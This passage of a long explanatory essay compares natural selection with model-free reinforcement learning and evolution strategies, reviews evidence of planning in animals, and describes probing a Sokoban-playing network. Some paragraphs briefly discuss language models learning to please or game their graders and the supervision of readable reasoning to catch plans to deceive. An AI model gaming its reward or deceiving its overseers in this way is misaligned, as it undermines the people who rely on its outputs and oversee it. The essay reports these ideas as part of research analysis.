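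The first reason covers two ways that training can change a model's reasoning. In a policy gradient method, each word of the reasoning can count as an action, so a reward for the final answer makes every word that led to it more likely, including any about how to please the grader. Developers can also score the reasoning itself, for instance by penalising a plan to deceive the user. Only the second is supervision of the reasoning, and it requires reasoning that someone or something can read. The reader who made the argument expected developers to move towards models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would make such supervision much harder.

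By Pope's measure, a chain of reasoning is a very small inner process. If a model writes 50,000 words between updates, and we generously count each word as one step of learning, a brain still takes about 25,000 times as many steps in a generation. Mowshowitz would object that nobody knows what ratio matters. A chain also resembles a life in that what the model worked out is lost when the chain ends, unless training captures it or the model saves it somewhere.

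A model that keeps notes for later sessions can save what it learns, much as people do through culture. Pope's reason for not expecting a human-style jump would still partly apply, because most of what the model knows is in its weights and was never at risk of being lost. But the notes could add up to something important if the model were good at telling which of its ideas were worth keeping, as Byrnes's mathematicians are.

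## Is natural selection the same kind of process as model-free reinforcement learning?

The argument from evolution works only if natural selection learns without a model. It is more persuasive if selection also changes organisms roughly the way reinforcement learning changes a policy. Biologists have equations for selection, so we can check this in some detail.

### The Price and Lande equations

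Suppose half the squirrels in a wood bury 10 nuts each autumn and half bury 20, so the average is 15. Those that bury 20 leave 1.2 times as many young as the average squirrel, and the others leave 0.8 times as many. If young squirrels bury the same number of nuts as their parents did, 60% of the next generation will bury 20 and the average will rise to 16.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides such a change into two parts:

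Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here *z* is a trait, such as the number of nuts buried, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation. Relative fitness, *w*, is an organism's fitness divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. For the squirrels it is 16 − 1 × 15, or one nut. Δz is the average trait of a parent's young minus the parent's own trait, and E is an average over all parents. If every young squirrel buried half a nut fewer than its parent, the second term would be −0.5 and the population's average would rise by only half a nut.

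Lande's equation describes the part of the change that selection causes:

Δz̄ = G × ∇ ln W̄

*G* is the trait's genetic variance, which measures how much organisms differ in the trait because of their genes. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ is how steeply its natural logarithm rises as the average trait rises. With several traits, *G* becomes a table of variances and covariances. If the trait follows a bell curve, ∇ ln W̄ equals the slope of relative fitness against the trait. The number of nuts each squirrel buries doesn't follow a bell curve, but using that slope still gives the right answer here. Relative fitness rises by 0.04 per nut and the variance is 25, so the average rises by 25 × 0.04, or one nut. If every squirrel buried 15 nuts, *G* would be zero and selection could not change the average, even if burying more would be useful.

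Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that Lande's equation is gradient ascent, a method that people usually contrast with evolution. Neither Lande's equation nor the Price equation has a term for predicting anything, but this doesn't show that selection is model-free, because the Price equation is true of any change in an average. It would give the same covariance if a breeder with a detailed model of squirrel genetics had chosen which squirrels could mate. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, recounts that critics have called the equation a mere tautology, while the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank regards its generality as a strength. The reason to call natural selection model-free is the biological fact that mutations arise whether or not they would help.

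### Evolution strategies

Engineers apply the same idea to neural networks in algorithms called evolution strategies. The algorithm makes *N* copies of a network with weights θ, adds a small random change to every weight of each copy, and gives each copy a score. It then changes the original weights by

Δθ = α × (1 / Nσ) × Σ εᵢ × f(θ + σεᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets the size of the changes. *f* is a copy's score, Σ sums over all copies, and α is the learning rate. Suppose one copy has a certain weight raised and scores 6, while another has it lowered by the same amount and scores 4. The algorithm raises that weight without any analysis of why raising it helped.

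Since the random numbers average zero, the average of ε × *f* is the covariance between the random changes and the scores, like the first term of the Price equation. If the copies instead left offspring in proportion to their scores, the average weights would shift by σ² × ∇ ln J, where *J* is the average score of all possible copies. This is Lande's equation with σ² as the genetic variance.

The evolution strategy is also a form of REINFORCE, Williams's policy gradient algorithm. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the strategy's update in the same form, as a fitness score multiplied by the gradient of a log-probability, but the probability is that of drawing a particular set of weights rather than choosing a particular action. The strategy therefore tries out different policies instead of different actions.

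### A rare gene and a rare action

The two processes can still move at very different speeds. Take a gene carried by a share *p* of the population, with a fitness advantage *s* over the alternative. In replicator dynamics, the standard model in evolutionary game theory,

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × s

Now let *p* be the probability that a policy chooses one of two actions, and *s* the difference in reward between them. Policies usually compute *p* from a weight *x* that can take any value, using the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Expected reward rises with *x* at the rate p(1 − p)s, so the policy gradient changes *x* at α times that rate. But *p* itself changes with *x* at the rate p(1 − p), so the factor comes in twice:

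rate of change of p = α × p² × (1 − p)² × s

At *p* = 0.01, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0099, so with a learning rate of α = 1 the policy gradient is about a hundred times weaker than selection. If *s* is 0.1, the gene goes from 1% to 50% in about 46 units of time, while the action takes about 1,080 to do the same. A higher learning rate speeds up every stage by the same factor. With α = 4, the two rates match at 50%, but the policy gradient is still about 25 times weaker at 1%.

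The natural gradient removes the difference. It divides each step by the Fisher information, which measures how much the policy's probabilities respond to a change in *x*. Here that is p(1 − p), so one of the two factors of p(1 − p) cancels and the replicator equation remains. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this for any number of types and describes the plain gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a reinforcement learning algorithm on the same idea, and *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes that the algorithm's updates lack the policy gradient's extra weighting by the policy. The mouse's rule for learning which way to turn also has the replicator form, since its average change is α × p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. So the plain policy gradient differs from selection here,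 but not all model-free reinforcement learning does.

Learning quickly about rare actions makes an agent's updates more variable. An agent that tries an action once in a hundred runs has to give that one result a hundred times the weight to get the average right. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the plain policy gradient but not in the replicator version, whose updates therefore vary more. With α = 0.1, a single rewarded try raises an action's probability from 1% to 10.9% under the mouse's rule, but only to 1.1% under the sigmoid policy. This is less of a problem in natural selection because every type is tested at once. In a population of a million squirrels, 10,000 carry a gene whose share is 1%.

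The two equations also differ in what happens to equally good behaviours. Suppose two such behaviours start with shares of 2% and 1%, and a single worse behaviour makes up the rest. Under replicator dynamics, the first stays exactly twice as common as the second. Under the plain policy gradient, the first is six times as common as the second by the time the worse behaviour has fallen to 50%, and about fifty times as common by the time it has fallen to 1%.

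This gives weak support to Turner's claim that whatever an agent cares about first will win out over a later interest in reward, even if both earn the same reward. The support is weak because the calculation gives each behaviour its own weight, whereas motives in a real network share most of their weights. And if a language model already has some inclination to please its grader when reinforcement learning begins, the same calculation would favour that inclination.

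### How far the unification goes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection and most training algorithms into one formula:

Δθ = M × f + b + ξ

The force *f* is the slope of performance against each parameter, and the metric *M* rescales the step in each direction. The bias *b* covers other systematic changes to the parameters, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, *M* is the covariance of the traits. In plain gradient descent, *M* is a fixed step size. In Newton's method, *M* is the inverse of the curvature, so steps are long where the slope is steady and short where it changes quickly.

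An engineer chooses *M*, but selection can act only on the variation a population already has, and it depletes that variation. The squirrels' variance falls from 25 to 24 after one generation, and it is below 5 once 95% of them bury 20 nuts. Frank notes that CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy, avoids this because it is designed to maintain its variance. It also adjusts its random changes to fit what has worked before, which mutation cannot do.

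Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", since it sorts an algorithm into parts without identifying a population that would evolve that way. *Direct From Darwin* starts from the population instead. Imagine following the descendants of one organism. At first there is no variation, so selection has no effect. Mutation then adds an amount μ² to the variance in every generation, and the lineage climbs faster and faster. To keep the calculation manageable, one can follow a randomly chosen part of the lineage with less variation, but the random choice adds noise. The variance of that noise has to be

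W = μ² − (V′ − V)

where *V* is the variance of the group one is following and V′ is its variance a generation later. *V* also acts as the learning rate.

Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent with this noise is, to a good approximation, a faithful simulation of an evolving population. So are many versions of Newton's method and the natural gradient. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, is one only if its momentum term is changed. REINFORCE also follows a noisy gradient, but its noise comes from sampling actions and may not have the required size.

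The proof assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that mutation is blind, and that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its rivals are. Real squirrels satisfy only the assumption about mutation. They reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes that work well together, and fitness often depends on how common an organism's rivals are.

### Fitness is not a fixed objective

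Selection can lower a population's fitness, as with the trees that shade one another. A type's advantage can also depend on how common it is. Suppose some squirrels steal nuts instead of burying them, and let *p* be the share of thieves. A thief leaves 2 − *p* young and a squirrel that buries nuts leaves 1.6 − 0.5*p*, so both do worse as theft spreads. Thieves have the advantage until they make up 80% of the population. As their share rises from zero to that level, the average number of young falls steadily from 1.6 to 1.2.

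Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, but it doesn't rule this out if it covers only the part of the change that natural selection causes. According to LaGatta, Price thought Fisher meant only that part, and that people had misread the theorem as a claim about the total change. With relative fitness, the rest of the change always cancels the gain from selection, because average relative fitness is always one, as Frank (2017) explains in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*. In the original example, selection raises the squirrels' average from 1 to 1.04 by the old standard, but each squirrel then competes against a better population, so the average is 1 again.

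Some reinforcement learning methods also compare competitors with one another, as evolution does. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method that developers use to train language models, has a model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the group's average. These relative scores always average zero, but they are based on a fixed standard, such as whether the answer is correct, and the share of correct answers can keep rising. Reinforcement learning is more like evolution when agents train against each other, because the reward for a strategy then depends on what the opponents have learned.

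The environment also changes from one generation to the next. For example, one generation of birds might have to avoid snakes and the next might have to avoid cars. Grimmer borrows the word "seascape" for a fitness landscape that shifts in this way.

"Training increases reward" is therefore a much clearer statement than "evolution increases fitness". This supports Sotala's view that fitness is a measure of selection rather than its target. It also makes human indifference to genetic fitness weaker evidence about a network that training has pushed towards the same reward millions of times.

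### What selection learns from a lifetime

Natural selection gets very little information from each generation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Frank derives from the Price equation, measures this information by how far the shares of the different types move. The squirrels moved from 50–50 to 60–40, which is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.03 bits for the whole population. Even if half of all squirrels died young purely because of their genes, and the rest bred equally, the figure would be one bit.

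An animal makes millions of decisions, but selection responds only to how many descendants the animal leaves, and that number gives little information about which decisions helped. Reinforcement learning with one reward at the end of a long task has the same difficulty. A policy gradient method at least keeps a record of which actions the agent took, whereas an evolution strategy uses only the final score of each copy of the agent.

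Selection also shapes a brain only through the genes that guide its growth. Grimmer's equations allow one genotype to produce different organisms in different surroundings, and they average the results into a single fitness. A squirrel that hides nuts by instinct and one that plans for winter would therefore have identical terms in the equations if they left the same number of young. The mathematics can show that selection increases fitness without foresight, but not what kind of mind, if any, the resulting organisms have.

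### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Since 2025, researchers have used evolution strategies to train large language models, so there are now cases in which the outer process is an evolutionary algorithm and the product is good at reasoning. Few people had expected this to work with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did it with only 30 altered copies per update, on models with up to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. These are some of their accuracies, in per cent:

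| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across seven models, the evolution strategy gained 36.4 points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model almost never solved a puzzle, so the policy gradient methods had almost no successes to reinforce. Altering the weights can produce a copy that does things the original would hardly ever try. Turner's point that an agent may never stumble on its reward button is therefore less reassuring for evolution strategies.

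The evolution strategy's advantage over GRPO may depend on the setup. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer 4-billion-weight model on Countdown and got 78.6% with an evolution strategy and 74.5% with GRPO. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly perpendicular direction.

Hoy and colleagues explain most of that distance as a random walk. Many changes to the weights don't affect the task, so nothing corrects them, and they add up to a squared distance of about α² × d × T / N after *T* updates to *d* weights. With their settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 updates and 30 copies), this predicts a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3 after the first task. This is something like genetic drift in biology. The random walk also has side effects. Accuracy on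 MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points over the four tasks with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO, although the evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions.

A formula in Kaya and Hashemi's *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) implies that, for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 random directions, the random error in each update is about 750 times as large as the true gradient. But the average update points in the right direction. When they averaged over 8,192 directions in small blocks of a language model, the result pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the ordinary gradient. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as networks grow, provided the random changes are small enough.

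Their method, EGGROLL, needs so little computation for each random change that it can test huge populations. It raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. Kaya and Hashemi then found a way to test each random change once instead of twice. With the same training time, their version brought a 14-billion-weight model to 79.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.2% for EGGROLL, and to 52.8% on the harder MATH-500, compared with 44.7%.

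All of these models had already learned from huge amounts of text through gradient descent, so evolution strategies only improved reasoning they already had. Sarkar and colleagues also used evolution strategies to train a small language model from scratch, with 1,048,576 altered copies per update. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a similar-sized network trained by plain gradient descent, but training took about 180 times as much computing time. A model at that level is far from able to reason. Biological evolution is still the only evolutionary process known to have produced capable planners from scratch.

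In biology, blind variation and selection always come with the loss of what each brain has learned, but these experiments separate the two. An evolution strategy varies and selects the network's weights directly, and each update starts from what the network has already learned. Pope's objection that evolution throws away each brain's learning therefore does not apply to it. He objects to the way animals inherit, and a developer can use an evolutionary algorithm without copying that.

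There is less evidence about goals. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether they were right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers penalised it enough for drifting from the original model. The evolution strategy never did, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because it favours weights whose slightly altered copies also score well, and a trick that depends on exact weights will fail in most of the copies. Similarly, high mutation rates in simulated evolution favour organisms that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness. But this would filter out only fragile tricks. A model with a robust tendency to work out what its grader will reward would pass that tendency on to nearly all its copies, which would also score well.

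## Which animals plan, and when planning pays

The equations of selection apply equally to instinct and planning. To find out whether selection has produced planners, and how often, we have to look at what animals do when instinct or habit would produce the wrong behavior.

### Success without plans

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. Receptors on its surface bind to food molecules, and slow chemical changes to those receptors record the concentration from a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble.

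This is enough to bring the cell to food. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second and is equally likely to head up or down the gradient after each tumble. If runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average and runs down last 1 second, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or about two body lengths a second. The cell compares the present with the past, but it does not predict what a turn would do and has no alternatives to compare.

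Animals with brains also rely on reactions of this kind. Many fish have a neuron, the Mauthner cell, that speeds up their escape from predators. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, point out that this circuit disappears in vertebrates after the amphibians. A fish that escapes this way behaves sensibly without considering other places it could go. Sensible behaviour is therefore poor evidence of planning, and a useful test needs a situation in which an animal that plans would act differently from one that follows habit.

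### Food the animal no longer wants

The oldest such test is outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then either lets the rat eat pellets until it is full or makes it ill after it eats them. Next, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever with the food supply switched off, so it cannot learn anything new from the results of pressing.

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the logic to two psychologists. Edward Thorndike's theory implies that past pellets strengthened the habit of pressing, so the rat should keep pressing. Edward Tolman's implies that the rat knows pressing leads to pellets, so it should press less once it no longer wants them. But a rat that has lost its appetite in general might also press less. Akam and colleagues explain that experimenters therefore often train rats on two levers that give different flavours of food, then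 devalue only one flavour. A rat that favours the lever for the other flavour must know which lever leads to which food.

After moderate training, rats press the lever less for the devalued food. After long training, they press about as often as they did before the devaluation. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews these results and two exceptions. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Going to the food tray, which comes just before eating, also stayed sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner.

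Brain damage can disrupt one kind of behaviour and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keep adjusting to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, fail to adjust even after moderate training. But *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, warns that a rat may fail the test because it cannot retrieve what it knows, rather than because a habit has taken over.

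Passing the test does not require much planning either. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an agent that stores, for each action, which situations tend to follow it. When one of those situations loses value, the agent can lower its estimate of every action that leads there without working through the steps in between. The agent predicts consequences, but from a stored summary that goes out of date when the routes between situations change.

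Devaluation also gives some evidence about a rat's goals. A rat that refuses pellets after an illness is turning down food that would still nourish it. It is following learned likes and dislikes, which usually help it survive and breed but don't here. So a rat that adjusts its lever pressing after devaluation is acting on knowledge of consequences, but its goal is to get food it likes rather than to have descendants.

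### Why a brain would keep both

If planning is more flexible, it seems odd that practice should replace it with habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that each method is more accurate in different circumstances, and simulated an animal that has both. Its planner learns where each action leads and calculates

value of an action = Σ P(next situation | action) × best value available there

Suppose the animal believes that pressing the lever delivers a pellet 90% of the time. If a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. When pellets become worthless, the same calculation immediately gives 0. The habit system has stored only the 0.9, and can change it only through new experience of pressing.

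The simulated animal also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one. Early in training, the planner's estimate is more certain, because a single discovery about the food immediately changes the planner's value for every action that leads to it, whereas the habit system's stored values update only one step further back at a time. But the researchers assumed that each step of looking ahead adds some error. After long training, that error made the planner less certain than the habit system about pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not about visiting the tray, which is one step away.

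With two actions and two foods, the simulated animal had less experience of each action. It also gave old experience less weight, since the task might have changed, so its stored values never became reliable enough to take over. The simulation therefore reproduced all four main findings from rats, though partly because of the assumed error in looking ahead, and the researchers were aiming for the general pattern rather than exact response rates. It still offers a reason why selection might favour an animal that plans only some of the time.

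### The two-step task

The two-step task yields hundreds of informative choices per subject, whereas a devaluation test yields only a few. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each played 201 rounds of the task. In every round, a person chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. Each screen offered a choice between two more options, whose chances of paying out money slowly drifted.

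Suppose character A usually leads to a green screen and B to a blue one, and a player thinks both screens are worth 0.5. The player picks B, lands on green by chance, and wins. If that raises the estimate for green to 0.6, the two characters are now worth

A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53

So a planner switches to A, while a habit learner sticks with B. The 17 people did some of each. Fourteen tended to repeat whatever had just won, and ten took into account how they had reached the screen, as a planner would. In the model that fitted best, planning had a median weight of 39% and habit 61%.

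Rats seemed to do better. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, trained 19 rats on a version in which they poked ports instead of choosing characters. The usual route occurred 80% of the time. One of the final ports gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. Every rat showed the planning pattern, and adding habit learning to the model did not improve its fit. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, found a mixture of planning and habit in their rats.

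It would be surprising if rats planned more consistently than people. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, researchers found no habit learning in rats on this task and suggested that the rats' longer training might explain why. But long training makes rats less flexible in devaluation tests. Practice may instead have taught them a better habit.

### Habits that look like plans

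Akam and colleagues describe two habits that can pass for planning on this task. Call the two final places *a* and *b*, and let A and B be the first choices that usually lead to them. The simpler habit has four fixed rules: after a reward in *a* choose A, after a reward in *b* choose B, after no reward in *a* choose B, and after no reward in *b* choose A. The more refined habit uses a running estimate of which place is currently good, with one fixed response if it is *a* and another if it is *b*.

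The table shows the share of rounds that each strategy wins in a simplified version of the task, where the usual route occurs 80% of the time and the chance of a payoff is either 80% or 20%. The figures for habit and planning come from Akam and colleagues' simulations. The figures for the four rules and for perfect knowledge are simple calculations, and the calculation for the four rules ignores the rounds on which the payoffs swap.

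| Strategy | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 50% |
| Repeating what was rewarded | 59% |
| The four fixed rules | 61% |
| Planning | 65% |
| Always knowing which place is good | 68% |

The running estimate with fixed responses did about as well as planning, so an animal has little to gain from planning once it has learned this habit. The usual statistical analysis can also mislead, since Akam and colleagues found that even the simplest habit learner can show the planning pattern, although a correction removes it. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports that small changes to the task can also produce this pattern in a habit learner.

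Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, faced this problem with 18 mice. After 181,323 rounds, they could not tell from the choices alone whether the mice were planning or combining a running estimate with a habit. They then looked at dopamine, which rises when an animal's prospects improve. A reward at the upper port lowered the dopamine response when the lower port lit up in the next round. The mice had evidently worked out that when one port is good the other is bad, which an animal that values each port separately would miss. The researchers took this as support for the running estimate, but it does not rule out planning, because a planner could also know that the ports are linked.

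Occasionally reversing the routes stops these fixed responses from working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports 230,237 rounds of this version from 17 mice. The mice made the better first choice 68% of the time by the end of a stretch with constant odds. They also adapted somewhat faster when the routes changed than when the payoffs did. The best-fitting model combined planning with habit, though it needed several other features, such as a tendency to repeat earlier choices. When the researchers interfered with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice made less use of what they had learned about the routes, but rewards still strengthened their choices. This is the best evidence so far from the two-step task that rodents plan, though in combination with habit.

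### Activity that runs ahead of the animal

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which is active when an animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, researchers can work out where the animal is, but sometimes the cells represent a place where it is not. Mugan and MacIver describe a maze experiment by Adam Johnson and David Redish in which a rat paused at a junction while the position its place cells represented moved ahead of it. It looks very much as if the rat was imagining the routes before it picked one.

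Later recordings fit this interpretation. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, the paths the cells represented extended further ahead as rats learned where the reward was. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, about 64% of the cells active while rats waited in a start box represented the way out to the food, and under 4% were active only on the way back. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) found that bursts of activity in the three seconds before an animal set off depended on where it was about to go.

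These results are correlations, so the activity representing places ahead of the animal may not cause its choice. As *Is there a pilot in the brain?* explains, place cells also replay past journeys within about a tenth of a second, both in sleep and at rest, which many researchers think helps to store memories. Rats may also be able to find a goal in a simpler way, by following directions signalled by place cells, without imagining a route. In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O’Keefe (2022) found that place cells fire more strongly when a rat faces certain directions, and that together these directions point towards the goal from all over the maze. When the goal moved, the point where the directions converged moved too.

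Interfering with the brain gives more direct evidence. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that switching off either the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex reduced planning in rats on the two-step task. This result has the task's usual weakness, and *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. The Sokoban network provides clearer evidence than rats in one respect, because researchers could change particular plans inside it, whereas switching off a whole brain region could disturb a choice in many ways.

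### When planning pays

Planning takes time and energy, so it should evolve only where it earns them back. Imagine an animal that makes daily trips for food, which moves to a new place every *T* trips. An animal of habit goes hungry on *k* trips after each move before it changes its ways. A planner sees signs of the move and goes straight to the new place, but planning costs it a fraction *c* of each meal, and its predictions are wrong on a fraction *e* of trips. Planning is better if

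k / T > c + e

If *k* is 10, *c* is 0.02 and *e* is 0.03, planning does better than habit when the food moves more often than once in 200 trips. If it moves much less often, habit does better, and if it stays put for many generations, the Baldwin effect may turn the habit into an instinct. Frequent change favors planning only if the world still behaves in ways the animal can predict. When the food moves at random and leaves no signs, *e* is so large that the planner does no better than a guesser.

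The animal also has to notice things early enough to act on the prediction. Mugan and MacIver argue that this rarely happens under water, where animals can see only a short distance and a fish may have about a second to respond to a predator. When vertebrates moved onto land around 380 million years ago, the distance they could see grew about a hundredfold.

To test whether this would have favoured planning, they simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. A predator that averaged one and a half times the prey's speed chased it three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. In the simulated open water, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. On the simulated land, it could see any distance, but obstacles hid parts of the grid from both animals.

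The planning prey imagined up to 5,000 future situations before every move, including the predator's likely responses, and planned afresh after the predator moved. With four directions to choose from, six moves give 4,096 possible sequences and 14 moves give about 268 million, so the prey could look only about six moves ahead. The prey with habits picked a path that had led to safety before, favouring the most successful paths, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

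In open water, planning became more useful as prey saw farther, but the successful paths were all similar, mostly following the edges, so habit worked just as well. On land, habit also did about as well as planning when there were few obstacles or very many. With a moderate number, in patches of open and closed ground like a savanna, prey that planned survived significantly more often than prey that relied on habit. The planners hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way. Planners that could see no more than five squares lost this advantage, doing no better in the same patchy habitats than far-sighted prey that relied on habit.

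Another simulated prey followed habits in enclosed areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected open ones, yet it survived about as often as one that planned at every step. Similarly, Johnson and Redish's rats showed look-ahead activity when they paused at a junction.

The simulation made planning easy by giving the planner a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, with no penalty for calculating. The habit was also unusually rigid. A real animal can turn left when a predator comes from the right, even without a plan. The grid allows at most 225 × 225, or 50,625, combinations of positions for the two animals, so a table with one good move for each could guide the prey well whenever it could see the predator. But the table would be useless in a habitat with different obstacles, where a planner would need only a new map. The case for planning is therefore strongest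 for animals that encounter many different surroundings, a condition the simulation did not test.

### How often selection has produced planners

Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began before animals chased each other at speed by sight, in early mammals that navigated by smell in places where dangers and food stayed fairly stable. They find good evidence of planning in mammals and birds. Reptiles have something like mental maps but show less sign of planning with them, perhaps because looking ahead takes a larger or faster brain. Many fish have maps too. Most of their known hunting and escape behaviour is stereotyped, although groupers and moray eels hunt together. Among invertebrates, the best evidence comes from jumping spiders and from cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, which all have far sharper sight than most of their relatives.

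Spiders and cephalopods matter more to the argument from evolution than another clever mammal would, though the question would arise even if they didn't plan. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so if octopuses plan, selection has very likely produced planners more than once.

Evolution has rarely produced organisms that plan. The known candidates are a few groups of animals, most of which have good long-range senses and food or enemies that move. Bacteria, plants and fungi have been under selection for at least as long as animals, and nothing suggests that any of them plan. Rats can plan, but they stop planning a lever press once they have repeated it often enough.

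## Do networks trained without a model learn to plan?

Researchers can inspect and change every number inside a trained network, but they can't examine or alter a rat's brain that completely. A network that plays a puzzle game is therefore a better test than most animals of whether learning without a model can produce an agent that plans.

Earlier work had hinted that networks trained without a model can learn to plan. Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the two-step task, and the networks chose as a planner would. They reported the same pattern in a 2018 study, which proposed that dopamine trains the front of the brain in a similar way. But a learned habit could explain those choices.

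In 2019 Freeman, Metz and Ha were inspired by evolution, which produced brains that predict things without ever rewarding prediction directly. They hid the real surroundings from an agent on many time steps and gave it the output of a second network instead. Although they trained the whole system only to get reward, the second network learned to roughly predict what the agent would have seen. However, they had included that network in the design to serve as a model, so training determined only what it computed.

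In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that a chess network represents good moves some turns ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not investigate a broader capacity to plan. The network also came from Leela Chess Zero, which learns much as AlphaZero does, by copying the moves that a built-in search preferred. Its look-ahead may therefore have come from that search, which engineers wrote.

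### The puzzle and the network

Bush and colleagues chose a case without these complications. Their version of Sokoban has an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so the level is lost if that corner is not a target. The player gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for having all four in place, and loses 0.01 on every turn.

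Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. A square's new numbers depend mostly on those of the squares around it. The network then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

Bush and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels with IMPALA, a policy gradient method. After 250 million steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few turns first, which suggests that it used the extra time to work out its moves. But a complicated set of habits might also explain both results, so the researchers looked inside the network.

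### Reading a plan out of the network

The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them. To find a plan, they first had to guess how the network would represent one. Their guess was that it would store two values for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the move will not happen.

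They looked for these facts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add up the results, once for each possible answer. With 32 numbers per square and five answers (up, down, left, right and never), each probe had only 160 weights. A large probe might compute the route itself, but one this small can do little except extract information the network already holds. For comparison, they trained probes of the same kind on the contents of the square instead of the network's memory.

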